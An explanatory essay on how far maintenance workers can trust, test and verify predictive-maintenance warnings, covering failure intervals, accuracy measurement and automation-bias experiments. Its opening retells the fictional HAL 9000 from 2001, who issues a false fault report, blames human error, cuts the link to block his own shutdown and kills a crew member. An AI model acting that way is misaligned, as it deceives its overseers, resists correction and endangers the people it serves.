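# Human trust in machine diagnoses that cannot easily be checked, as in predictive maintenance

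## What a machine claims when it predicts a breakdown

Predictive maintenance means servicing equipment when its data suggest it will fail, rather than on a fixed schedule or after a breakdown. Airlines, railways, trucking firms, steel plants and wind farms use it. Sensors record a machine's vibration, temperature or electrical current. Software compares those readings with a model of how the machine should behave, and if they differ enough, it warns a worker that the machine is likely to fail, even though it is still running. The worker often cannot see, hear or measure anything wrong, but must still decide whether to stop the machine. Researchers disagree about how people make that decision and how well they make it.

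A well-known fictional example comes from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in an episode that Stanley Kubrick's film and Arthur C. Clarke's novel tell differently. Filmsite's *2001* retells the film version with much of the dialogue. In it, the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, reports a fault in the AE-35 unit, part of the antenna system that keeps the crew in contact with Earth. HAL predicts that the unit will keep working within its limits until it fails completely, within 72 hours. The astronaut Dave Bowman swaps it for a spare, tests the old one and finds nothing wrong. HAL suggests putting it back and letting it fail. Mission Control then reports that an identical computer on Earth, given the same data, has found HAL to be wrong, and HAL blames human error for the discrepancy. Bowman and his colleague Frank Poole agree to reinstall the unit, but HAL kills Poole before anyone learns the result.

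The novel starts from the same 72-hour warning. SparkNotes has Poole making the swap and Bowman finding the removed unit sound, after which the two men differ about what the finding means. Bowman suspects the computer's fault predictor, while Poole thinks it likelier that their own test equipment is faulty, as LitCharts' *2001* summarises the chapter. Mission Control sides with the tests. HAL next warns that the replacement will fail within 24 hours. The chief programmer calls from Earth to explain how to shut HAL down, the link goes dead in the middle of his instructions, and HAL announces that the unit has failed as predicted. Bowman apologises for his doubts. (HAL had cut the link.)

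Poole's suspicion of the test equipment is more sensible than it looks, but the tests settle so little for a simpler reason. Bowman's instruments measured the unit's condition on the day he tested it, while HAL's prediction was about the following three days. In the film, HAL had said that the unit would work normally until it failed, so a clean test is compatible with the prediction. Putting the part back and waiting, as HAL proposed, would test the prediction directly, but few plant managers would agree to do that with a pump they need.

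### From sensor to work order

GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, uses the example of a tyre to distinguish three kinds of maintenance. Reactive maintenance means replacing the tyre after it bursts, which may happen at speed, damage the suspension and injure the people inside. Preventive maintenance means replacing it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Predictive maintenance means using sensor readings and historical records to find when to replace it, late enough to avoid waste but before it fails.

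Monitoring individual machines is appealing because most parts don't wear out on a predictable schedule. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) shows the lives of thirty identical ball bearings that testers ran to destruction on the same kind of rig. The lives vary so widely that no single replacement date would suit all the bearings. The guide also cites three studies, published between 1968 and 1982, in which 77 to 92 percent of failures followed no clear pattern of ageing.

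Such monitoring is often simple. For *When to Care*, the sociologist Röhl (2023) spent time in 2017 with the technicians who maintain track switches for Swiss Federal Railways. A diagnostic system measures the control current in a switch and compares it with a reference value. Moving the blades takes more current if they need oil or if something blocks them, and the system issues an error message when the current exceeds the reference value. The message becomes a ticket with a priority from one to four, and a crew drives out. Developers hope to add weather data and machine learning so that the ticket can give the number of days before the switch stops working.

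The model behind the comparison can be based on physics, such as how a crack of a given size changes vibration, or on past data, in which software finds patterns that preceded earlier failures. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes data-driven models as cheap to develop but often without any guarantee of performance, and notes that most working systems combine the two approaches.

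### One bearing, from first damage to seizure

In a water pump, the shaft may turn on a ball bearing that vibrates the same way for months. Then a small crack forms in the track the balls roll along, because dirt has got into the lubricant, the shaft is slightly out of line, or the metal has become fatigued.

Each time a ball passes over the crack there is a tiny knock. The average level of vibration hardly moves, so engineers look at other properties of the signal. One is kurtosis, which *CARLE* (2025), a study of methods for estimating bearing life, defines as

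$$K = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

where *x* is the vibration signal, *μ* its mean and *σ* its standard deviation. The fourth power makes rare, large deviations count for far more than common small ones, so a signal with occasional sharp knocks scores high even if it is quiet in between. High kurtosis typically goes with local defects such as fatigue cracks.

Someone has to choose the level above which a reading counts as a sign of a fault. *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings* (2026) sets this threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations of the readings from the bearing's early, presumably healthy life, and treats the first crossing as the start of the faulty period. If healthy readings followed a bell curve exactly and were independent of one another, about one in 740 would still exceed the threshold. A healthy pump read every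 ten minutes would then cross it about once every five days, so waiting for several crossings before alerting anyone makes sense.

After the first signs, little may change for a long time. *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation* (2026) describes this pattern in many test bearings, which deteriorate only weakly before they go through a transition and then decline rapidly. In the pump, fragments break away from the edges of the crack, the damaged patch spreads, friction and heat rise, and the bearing seizes. According to NASA's guide, resistance to failure often falls exponentially towards the end, so the final breakdown comes almost without notice.

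The detection-to-failure interval is the time between the first detectable sign of a failure and the failure itself. Engineers usually call it the P-F interval, for "potential failure" and "functional failure", and Apelgren's *Use P-F Intervals to Map, Avert Failures* ranks it among the most important and most misunderstood ideas in the field. It is misunderstood partly because both ends depend on more than the machine's physical condition. The start depends on the instrument, because damage normally begins before anyone can detect it, and a better sensor lengthens the interval even though the machine is unchanged. The end depends on what the owner requires. Reliabilityweb, a trade publisher, gives the example of a pump that has to deliver 100 gallons. At 105 gallons it shows a potential failure, and below 100 it has failed, even though it is still pumping.

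To see why the length matters, suppose the crack forms on day 0, a sensor could detect it from day 40, and the bearing seizes on day 100. The crew then has sixty days to order a part and choose a quiet weekend for the repair. A technician who takes readings with a handheld meter every ninety days may miss the whole interval. Once a machine has crossed its warning limit, NASA advises cutting the time between readings to between a third and a quarter of what it was, so quarterly visits become visits every three or four weeks.

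The same guide reproduces a diagram from a training course showing what an operator should be told at each stage. Just after detection, the analyst knows that the remaining life is limited but cannot predict it precisely, and should not tell the operator unless asked. The warning and recommended action come later, when the analyst is confident both in the estimate and that the machine is still safe to run. Later still, the remaining life is shorter than the estimate's margin of error, and the operator should already have acted. Under this scheme, the ideal warning reaches the worker while the machine is running safely, when the worker can notice less wrong with it than they could later.

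### Three claims that arrive as one

A warning such as "bearing 4, replace within 30 days" can rest on three claims. Each needs different evidence, and each can be true even if the next is false.

The weakest claim is that something is unusual. Pashami and colleagues call this an anomaly, meaning a significant departure from normal behaviour, where "normal" comes from the machine's own past or from a fleet of similar machines. The claim would be false if a sensor were loose or if somebody had recorded the baseline while the pump was idling. It would still be true if a heat wave or a heavier load had caused the unusual readings, even though the bearing was fine.

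The statement that this part is damaged is a diagnosis, a claim about what is wrong now. Someone can refute it by taking the bearing out and finding the track smooth under magnification, or by finding that the vibration comes from a badly aligned coupling further along the shaft. Different faults can produce similar symptoms, and as Pashami and colleagues point out, a crew that picks the wrong one replaces a healthy component and still suffers the breakdown. A diagnosis can at least be checked today, though often only by stopping the pump and dismantling it, and only if the inspection is good enough to find a small crack. Poole's doubt about the test equipment applies to this last condition.

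The strongest claim is that a part will fail within a given number of days. This is a prognosis, and it gives the part's remaining useful life, the estimated time before it stops working. A prediction that a bearing will fail within 30 days is false if the bearing still works on day 31 under the load that the estimate assumed. Pashami and colleagues call checking such estimates inherently difficult, because it means waiting until the end of the machine's life. If a crew replaces the bearing on day 10, nobody can observe whether it would have lasted until day 31. If the warning gives a 70 percent chance of failure within 30 days, only a record of many pumps could refute it, because a single pump's failure or survival is consistent with that estimate.

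The predicted number of days also depends on how researchers define remaining life. According to *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation*, researchers rarely observe the quantity that they train a model to predict, even in laboratory tests where bearings run until they break. They construct it from elapsed time, a failure threshold, a health indicator or some mixture of these, so two models could give the same bearing different remaining lives even if both had accurate sensor data. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) describes such predictions as generally unreliable, and arguably unnecessary, for a bearing that is still in its flat, healthy stage.

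One of Röhl's mornings with the Swiss technicians shows how easily the claims are confused. A diagnostic system reported a lowest-priority problem with a switch at Thalwil. An urgent job elsewhere delayed the crew, and the error message had gone by the time they arrived. They cleaned and oiled the blades anyway. A veteran colleague later told them that the switch had been serviced only days earlier, and he feared that the servicing itself was interfering with the diagnostic system. Presumably the current really had exceeded its reference value, but nobody found out whether anything had been wrong with the switch, let alone whether it was going to stick.

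### Four outcomes and two ways of going wrong

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the system gives a warning and whether the machine would break down within the stated period if nobody intervened. The worker can make a different mistake in each.

| | The machine is going to fail | The machine is not going to fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Correct warning; to reject it is under-reliance | False alarm; to follow it is over-reliance |
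| **No warning** | Miss; to trust the silence is over-reliance | Correct silence; to service the machine anyway is under-reliance |

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms depend on whether the system was right, regardless of the worker's reasons. A technician who follows a false alarm after weighing all the available evidence has over-relied on the system in this sense, but may still have decided well.

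Lowering the threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. A very early warning may count as a false alarm only because the failure is still far off. Whether a warning is correct also depends on what counts as failure. The Swiss engineers Röhl describes were trying to prevent stuck switches, but their system also sent tickets for blades that were only slightly harder to move, long before the technicians would have gone out on their own judgement. An engineer and a technician could agree about the condition of such a switch, yet the engineer could file the ticket as a correct warning and the technician as a false alarm.

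Claims about accuracy need the same care. GAO mentions an airline that says more than 95 percent of warnings are valid. "Valid" might mean that mechanics found some wear, or that the part would otherwise have failed in service, which is much harder to establish. Either way, the figure covers only the top row of the table and leaves out failures that came without a warning.

A good warning achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. GAO, drawing on a Pentagon inspector's report, says that predictive maintenance depends partly on maintainers' willingness to act. Pashami and colleagues go further, arguing that a system's effectiveness depends much less on the accuracy of its warnings than on how operators respond. There are four main views of how they respond. Some researchers think that people who work with a mostly reliable system rely on its cues instead of looking for evidence themselves, a tendency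 known as automation bias. Others reply that deferring is often reasonable, because the system's record can be better evidence than anything else the worker has. A third view is that the system gradually weakens workers' ability to question it, because it takes over the judgements through which they acquire and use their own knowledge. The fourth is that workers defer too little, and reject good warnings about machines that then break down.

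## Why a predicted breakdown is hard to confirm or refute

Whether workers defer too much or too little to a predictive maintenance system depends on how often its warnings are right, and a plant can run the system for years without finding that out. An inspection may miss early damage, and a single case cannot refute a probability. If a machine fails after the predicted date, its owner can say either that the warning was wrong or that the failure came late. Better instruments, more cases and stricter definitions help with these problems. But if workers repair the machine before it fails, no one can observe whether it would have failed without the repair.

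### Invisible damage, odds and missed dates

If a crew removes a bearing after a warning and finds the track smooth, they still can't be sure the warning was false. Fatigue cracks in bearings often start beneath the surface, where visual inspection can't detect them. Cutting the bearing into sections might reveal a crack, but it would also destroy a bearing that may have been sound.

According to *A two-level machine learning framework for predictive maintenance* (2022), engineers often don't know when a machine became faulty, even if they watched it fail. To train a model, they label the last stretch before the failure "unhealthy" and everything earlier "healthy". The paper acknowledges that the choice of boundary is somewhat arbitrary. If the boundary is 30 days, a warning 45 days before the breakdown counts as a false alarm, although a bearing may already have been cracked.

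Probabilities are even harder to test, because refuting a stated probability takes many cases. Suppose that fifty wind turbine gearboxes each have a stated 70 percent chance of failing within 30 days. If nobody intervenes, about 35 should fail, and if they fail independently the count will be between 29 and 41 about 95 percent of the time. Twenty failures would then be strong evidence against the estimate. But a wind farm might wait years for fifty comparable warnings, and gearboxes exposed to the same storms don't fail independently. There is also no agreed way to score the result. Saxena, Sankararaman and Goebel, in *Performance Evaluation for Fleet-based and Unit-based Prognostic Methods*, see a lack of consensus on what counts as good performance in prognosis.

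Suppose a compressor is predicted to fail within 30 days but fails on day 44. The supplier can say that the damage was real and that a light load slowed it down. The plant manager can answer that she stopped production based on a date that was wrong. Both have a point, but unless they agreed beforehand how late a failure could come and still count, the supplier can almost always claim to have been right, since every compressor eventually fails. If compressors of this type break down at random, on average once every three years, a warning issued at random has about a 3 percent chance of being followed by a failure within 30 days and about a 28 percent chance within a year.

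### A repair removes the evidence

When engineers act on a warning, they cannot observe what would have happened to the machine if they had not. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) treats this unobserved outcome as the central difficulty of maintenance. Engineers see only the outcome of the maintenance each machine actually received, so they never learn whether another choice would have been better.

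Good maintenance makes a predicted breakdown even harder to confirm or refute. *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (2023) defines the perfect policy as replacing each part at the last opportunity before it would have failed. A plant that managed this would never see a failure, but neither would one that replaced every part far too early. Reliabilityweb concludes that collecting failure data runs against the basic aims of modern maintenance, because a more effective programme leaves fewer failures to study.

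If a crew replaces the part after every warning, an accurate system and an inaccurate one can look the same. For example, systems at two plants might each issue 100 warnings that a part will fail within a stated period, with 14 of the first system's warnings right and 90 of the second's. Because the crews replace all the parts, none of those parts fails in either plant, and the crews have the same experience and the managers see the same report. But the first plant has thrown away 86 parts that would have lasted beyond the stated period, and the second has thrown away 10.

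Now let each plant choose 20 of the 100 machines at random and leave them running under watch, where that is safe.

| | 14 of 100 warnings right | 90 of 100 warnings right |
|---|---|---|
| Failures if the crew replaces all 100 parts | 0 | 0 |
| Expected failures among 20 machines left running | about 3 | about 18 |

These two results are very unlikely to be confused by chance. With the poor system, ten or more of the twenty machines would fail less than once in 100,000 trials. Even five machines would usually be enough, since three or more would fail about 2 percent of the time under the poor system and more than 99 percent of the time under the good one. Distinguishing systems that are closer in accuracy takes far more machines. A system that is right 80 times in 100 would produce 18 or more failures among the twenty in roughly one trial out of six, so the plant couldn't reliably tell it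 from the system that is right 90 times in 100.

### Why ignored warnings are a poor substitute

At most plants, some machines have kept running after a warning because the crew was busy or didn't believe it. These machines aren't a fair test of the warnings, because somebody chose which warnings to ignore. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the decisions under study also determine which outcomes anyone can see. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of college admissions, where nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have done.

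Judging a system only by the warnings that were ignored can make it look worse or better than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 warnings are right. An experienced crew ignores the 20 it finds least convincing, and 4 of those machines fail, so the system appears to be right 20 percent of the time. The better the crew is at spotting false alarms, the more misleading that figure becomes. In another plant with the same system, the production manager refuses to release the 20 busiest machines for maintenance. Because they run harder than the rest, 16 of them fail, and the system appears to be right 80 percent of the time.

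Analysts can correct for some of this by comparing machines of similar age, load and condition. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* proposes a similar approach, using past records to predict how a particular machine would fare under different maintenance schedules. Such estimates are reliable only if the records include whatever influenced the original choice. If a technician ignored a warning because the pump sounded fine, and nobody wrote that down, no later analysis can allow for it. Choosing at random which machines to service avoids the problem because the choice no longer depends on what the technician noticed.

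### "No fault found"

A workshop can still test the replaced part. If it finds nothing wrong, it usually records "no fault found", as Bowman did with the AE-35 unit. This result has at least three possible explanations besides a false alarm, though it is natural to read it as proof of one.

The fault may come and go. An electrical connector that loses contact when it is cold or shaking can work perfectly on a warm, steady bench. At Thalwil, the railway switch's error message had gone before the crew arrived. The damage may also be real but too slight for the workshop's test to detect, which is likely if the system is designed to warn early. Or the crew may have removed the wrong part, so something is still wrong with the machine. They can check whether the same warning comes back after the replacement. If it does, the cause is probably another component or the sensor itself.

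A no-fault-found rate depends on the quality of the workshop's tests as well as on the accuracy of the warnings. Suppose that 90 of 100 removed units are faulty and that the bench test catches 60 percent of real faults. The workshop will confirm 54 faults and send back 46 units marked "no fault found". A workshop with a perfect test would report the same 46 if only 54 of the units were faulty. An airline, a railway and a factory could report different rates for equally good warnings, so comparing their rates means little unless someone has measured what share of known faults each workshop's tests catch.

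Finding a fault doesn't settle the matter either, because, as with the airline's "valid" warnings, the fault may be no more than ordinary wear.

### Retraining on the plant's own repairs

Engineers retrain a model on newer records, which include repairs that the model itself prompted. If the model predicted that a bearing would fail in 30 days and a crew replaced it on day 10, the engineers can't observe when it would have failed, so it is unclear what they should enter for it.

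If they record a failure, because the crew evidently expected one, the poor system above is credited with 100 correct warnings instead of 14, and retraining will strengthen whatever mistakes produced the other 86. If they record a survival, because the bearing never broke, even the good system is credited with no correct warnings, and the retrained model will treat the vibration of a cracked bearing as harmless. Leaving the case out avoids both errors, but most of the remaining failures are ones the old model missed, so the new model gets few examples of the damage that the old one could recognise. *SurvCF(t)* (2026), which proposes a way of explaining predictions about machine lifetimes, describes most maintenance datasets as having few complete failures, and warns that treating the incomplete records as failures or discarding them biases the estimates.

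Statisticians have a better option, which is to enter the bearing's lifetime as censored: at least this long, exact length unknown. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) uses this method for plants that replace all their machines together at fixed intervals. Long-lived machines are the likeliest to be still working when the replacement comes, so an engineer who counts only completed lifetimes will mostly count short ones, and will then replace machines too often. The paper corrects for this with the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard formula for the share of parts that last beyond time *t*:

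$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here *dᵢ* is the number of parts that fail at time *tᵢ*, and *nᵢ* is the number still in service just before it. In a group of ten new pumps, one fails in month 4, the crew replaces three working pumps in month 6, and another fails in month 8, when six are still in service. The two pumps that failed lasted six months on average, but the formula gives 9/10 × 5/6 = 0.75, so an estimated three quarters of such pumps last longer than eight months.

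The formula for estimating pump lifetimes assumes that the pumps the crew took out were as likely to fail as those it left in. That is reasonable if the crew replaces pumps on a fixed schedule, but under predictive maintenance it takes out the pumps that look worst. The estimate is fine if the warnings are no better than chance, but if they are good, the remaining pumps are unusually healthy and the estimated lifetimes come out too long. To know how large a correction to make, the engineers would have to know how good the warnings are, which is what they were trying to find out.

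### What people go by when they see no outcomes

Maintenance workers have to form a view of the system before the statistics are settled. The experiments on what people base such a view on come from outside maintenance. They used online workers and students, who had no equipment at stake and no years of experience to draw on.

Lu and Yin asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. In each case, participants gave an answer, saw a model's answer and could then change their own. In the first twenty cases, which people in a pilot study had felt confident about, the model agreed with the majority's answer 40, 70 or 100 percent of the time, depending on the group, but it was right 70 percent of the time in every group. Participants were never told which answers were correct. In the next ten cases, which were harder, the model gave every group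 the same answers. Participants whose model had agreed with them most switched to its answer more often than those whose model had agreed with them least, by about half a standard deviation, and they leaned towards its answer both when it was right and when it was wrong.

In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin gave the model's accuracy as either 50 or 80 percent after the first twenty cases. People then relied on the model more when the stated accuracy was higher, and their earlier agreement with it had no clear effect. People seem to judge a model by agreement when they have no better evidence.

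The third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed with the model and when they disagreed. Neither had the simple effect Lu and Yin had predicted. Confident disagreement reduced reliance only among people who had also been confident when they agreed. The analysis used 308 of the 402 participants. Lu and Yin excluded the rest because the groups had ended up with different amounts of agreement, but excluding people for what they did after random assignment weakens the comparison.

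The closest later test mostly failed to find the effect. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) had 493 online workers predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. The algorithm agreed with each participant on nine, five or one of ten difficult cases. The amount of agreement made little difference to how often people followed the algorithm later. Agreement made them more confident in their own predictions, but only if they never saw the outcomes. Seeing the outcomes made people rely on the algorithm less. Among those it had rarely agreed with, 66 percent of final answers matched the algorithm's, compared with 76 percent when people did not see the outcomes.

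This doesn't straightforwardly refute Lu and Yin, because Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where people were unsure, whereas Lu and Yin used cases where people were sure. Fogliato and colleagues also told all participants that the algorithm was well calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, people who had this kind of information about performance relied on it instead of agreement.

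Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied how often the adviser was right. Students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the largest experiment, with 420 students, the chatbot was right on all of the first four questions or on none. On the fifth it argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt sure of. Among students who were told the correct answer after each discussion, 67 percent gave in if the chatbot had always been right and 21 percent if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment, where students were unsure about the last question, those without feedback gave in to the reliable chatbot 90 percent of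 the time and to the unreliable one 89 percent of the time.

The chatbot agreed with each student on exactly two of the first four questions, so students couldn't judge its quality from how often it agreed with them. Together with Lu and Yin's first experiment, this study suggests that when people can't see outcomes, they respond to agreement even when it is unrelated to accuracy, and overlook differences in accuracy that agreement doesn't reveal. The tasks differ too much to establish this, and Fogliato's results count against the claim that people respond to uninformative agreement.

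Some of the students saw only a one-line message with the recommended answer, which is closer to a maintenance warning than a chat is. Far fewer of them followed the recommendation, but the pattern was the same. With feedback, 25 percent followed the reliable source and 6 percent the unreliable one. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 percent.

If technicians behave like these volunteers, they will come to trust a system that agrees with them about badly worn bearings, and will extend that trust to early warnings they cannot judge. Agreement about obvious cases is some evidence that the system works, but only weak evidence that it is right about early faults, where a crew needs it most.

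Showing people a few of the system's mistakes does not reliably correct their trust in it. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), some of the 234 participants practised finding errors in a system that detects fake hotel reviews, and learned after each attempt whether its advice had been correct. The researchers hoped this would teach people when to rely on the system, but it made them rely on it less, and those who saw its weaknesses early underestimated how well it performed. Half of the practice cases deliberately contained wrong advice, so the exercise gave people an unrepresentative sample of the system's work, much as ignored warnings do.

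*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes misjudging how often a system is right from failing to tell in which cases it is right. Reminding technicians to think harder might help them tell these cases apart, but they still won't know how often the system is right if nobody has measured it.

### Ways to recover a track record

A plant that wants to know how good its warnings are has four main options.

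| Method | Cost | Risk | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantling replaced parts | Workshop time | Very low | Whether the part was damaged |
| Silent trial running | Months without any benefit from the system | The same as before the system arrived | False alarms and misses, where nobody intervenes |
| Delayed action on low-risk machines | Some breakdowns and extra monitoring | Moderate, if the machines have backups | How often warnings about such machines come true |
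| Test rigs | Equipment, and parts to destroy | Low, away from production | How damage develops under known loads |

Dismantling the removed part is the easiest check, and it can show whether the diagnosis was right. It can't show when the part would have failed, because a cracked bearing might have run for another week or another year. A workshop could run the bearing in a rig until it breaks, but removing and refitting it may cause new damage, and the rig won't reproduce the pump's exact load. The result may also not help the person deciding about the next warning enough to justify the workshop's time.

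In a silent trial, the system stores its warnings without showing them to the crew, who maintain the machines as before, so neither trust nor distrust can affect what happens. A silent trial is also the best way to find failures the system missed in normal operation, because it includes machines that received no warning. But the old maintenance schedule still removes some parts before they fail. A silent trial also raises a moral problem, because someone may know of a warning about a dangerous machine while a colleague works beside it. The plant needs a rule, set in advance, for when to tell the crew about a warning.

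The trial with the 20 machines delays action on the warnings, which is the most direct way to test whether they come true. Its cost depends on how often the system is right. Suppose a planned replacement costs $2,000 and a breakdown costs $5,000. If the system is right 14 times in 100, about three of the 20 machines break down, which adds $9,000, but the plant saves $34,000 on replacements it didn't need, so the trial saves about $25,000 overall. If the system is right 90 times in 100, the trial costs about $50,000 overall. The manager could limit that loss by delaying replacement on a few machines at a time and stopping once the answer is clear.

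To keep such a trial safe, the crew will normally stop a machine when its vibration reaches a danger limit and count the stop as a failure. The result therefore depends partly on whether the limit is well chosen. The result also applies only to the kind of machine in the trial. A warning system that does well on small pumps with backups may do badly on the one large turbine that has none.

Test rigs are most useful for new types of machine, which have no history of failures. Training slides from NASA's Prognostics Center of Excellence (2010) list validation on hardware testbeds among the group's aims, but describe how to verify a prognosis, especially on a new system, as an open question. A rig gives a complete history from first damage to breakdown, but engineers choose the loads and often create the damage. It doesn't show how many healthy machines in a real plant would set off the same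 warning.

Run-to-failure data can show whether a prediction of failure was right, but not whether acting on it would have helped. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) uses a standard NASA collection of turbofan engine data to study when to overhaul an engine. Every engine in the collection runs until it fails, without any maintenance, so the researchers had to assume what effect an overhaul would have.

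Operators have the fewest ways to test a warning where a mistake would do the most harm. No airline will leave a suspect engine on a passenger aircraft to see whether the warning was right. It has to rely on evidence from dismantled engines, test rigs and silent trials in which someone will intervene as soon as a prediction looks serious. None of these shows how often an engine with a serious warning would have failed in flight.

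## The view that people stop checking

A technician who gets a warning about a pump can usually check some evidence, such as the vibration trace, the oil or the date of the last service, even if none of it would prove the warning right or wrong. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, argue that a mostly reliable system leads people to check less of this evidence, or to look at it without taking it in. Their main experiments come from aviation, medicine and laboratory simulations, not maintenance.

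### A shortcut and two kinds of error

*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes automation bias as a mental shortcut. People might take it for three main reasons. Reading one message takes less effort than comparing five gauges. People also tend to assume, often correctly, that the computer has analysed more data than they could, and analysed it better. And a message draws attention away from the raw readings, especially when the person has other work to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews earlier studies and finds that people neglect to monitor automation when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

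Acting on a wrong cue, such as replacing a good bearing after a false alarm, is an error of commission. Missing a fault because the system gave no warning is an error of omission. Both are forms of over-reliance. Automation bias, unlike over-reliance, describes how someone reached a decision, so a technician who replaces a bearing without checking anything may be showing automation bias even if the bearing was cracked. Experimenters mostly detect the bias through errors, so they need a case where the system is wrong and the participant has a way to discover that.

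Complacency, a related idea from research on people who supervise automatic processes, means monitoring such a process too little. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, regard following advice without verifying it as much the same thing. But automation bias can also take a second form, in which someone sees the contrary evidence and follows the computer's advice anyway. Reminding people to check might help with the first form but would do little for the second.

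### The engine fire that wasn't there

In the best-known experiment, 25 airline pilots flew between Los Angeles and San Francisco in a simulated cockpit with displays like those of a Boeing 747-400, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The researchers reminded them of five indicators of an engine fire besides a warning message. During one flight, a fire message appeared while the other instruments showed a normal engine. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. Yet the pilots said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Many also remembered confirming signs that the simulator had never displayed.

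Mosier and colleagues told some pilots they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

All of these pilots had automated help, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without it. Skitka made that comparison in *Automation*, a report to NASA, using 80 students and a much simpler flying task. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed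 an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid, judging its instructions to be right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which people underestimated an imperfect aid in the same way. People can apparently have a low opinion of a system and still follow it when the instruments disagree, so asking technicians how much they trust a warning system may reveal little about what they do with its warnings.

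### Checking everything and missing the contradiction

The closest laboratory equivalent to a maintenance diagnosis is a simulation of the life-support system in a space capsule. When a valve leaks or jams or a sensor fails, an automated aid names the fault, and the operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs before ordering a repair. Each reading appears for ten seconds after a mouse click, so the computer can record what the operator looked up.

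Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students on this system for several hours and gave 42 of them a diagnostic aid. They warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them to verify each diagnosis. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the next one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students ordered the wrong repair. Thirteen of the 14 students who worked without an aid identified the fault correctly.

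The records of the students' clicks only partly support the obvious explanation, that 18 correct diagnoses had led them to stop checking. Over time they looked up fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. They still looked up about 94 percent of those they needed to verify a diagnosis, and that figure didn't fall significantly. A sensible engineer would also drop the redundant checks and keep the essential ones.

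The students did check less when checking took more work. They completed about 98 percent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91 percent for the most complex, where they had to intervene in the system and watch how it responded. They were most likely to skip the intervention when using a version of the aid that carried out the whole repair once they approved the diagnosis. In a plant, the most informative checks usually require this kind of intervention, such as stopping a pump and opening it.

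More surprisingly, 11 of the 18 students who ordered the wrong repair had looked up all the readings needed to show that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error had spent longer on each reading than they had for the earlier, correct diagnoses, while those who missed it had not. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in.

A second experiment, with 88 students, tested this by stopping the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asking what the readings had been. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis. Six of them hadn't looked up everything they needed. The other five had, but four couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but the flow had been much lower. The fifth knew that the readings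 contradicted the diagnosis but couldn't clearly explain why he had accepted it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

Four people are too few to establish how common this is. The students may instead have taken in the reading, accepted the diagnosis, and then misremembered the reading to match, much as the pilots remembered signs of a fire. Either way, a log of their clicks would show that they had done everything right. So if a plant makes technicians open the vibration graph before they can close a ticket, the record of opened graphs is weaker evidence of checking than it looks.

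### What people learn from seeing the aid fail

The aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure. The early failure also made students check more of the necessary readings (97 percent, against 92 percent in the other group), and they kept this up even as their stated trust in the aid recovered over the next 20 correct diagnoses.

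The number of correct diagnoses in a row seemed to matter less. Six of the 44 students who had seen five correct diagnoses since the start of the session, or since the early failure, accepted the final wrong one, as did five of the 44 who had seen twenty. So few students made this error that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and twenty diagnoses in an afternoon are a poor test of how people respond to two years of reliable service. Still, the results do not support the idea that people become steadily less vigilant with each correct warning.

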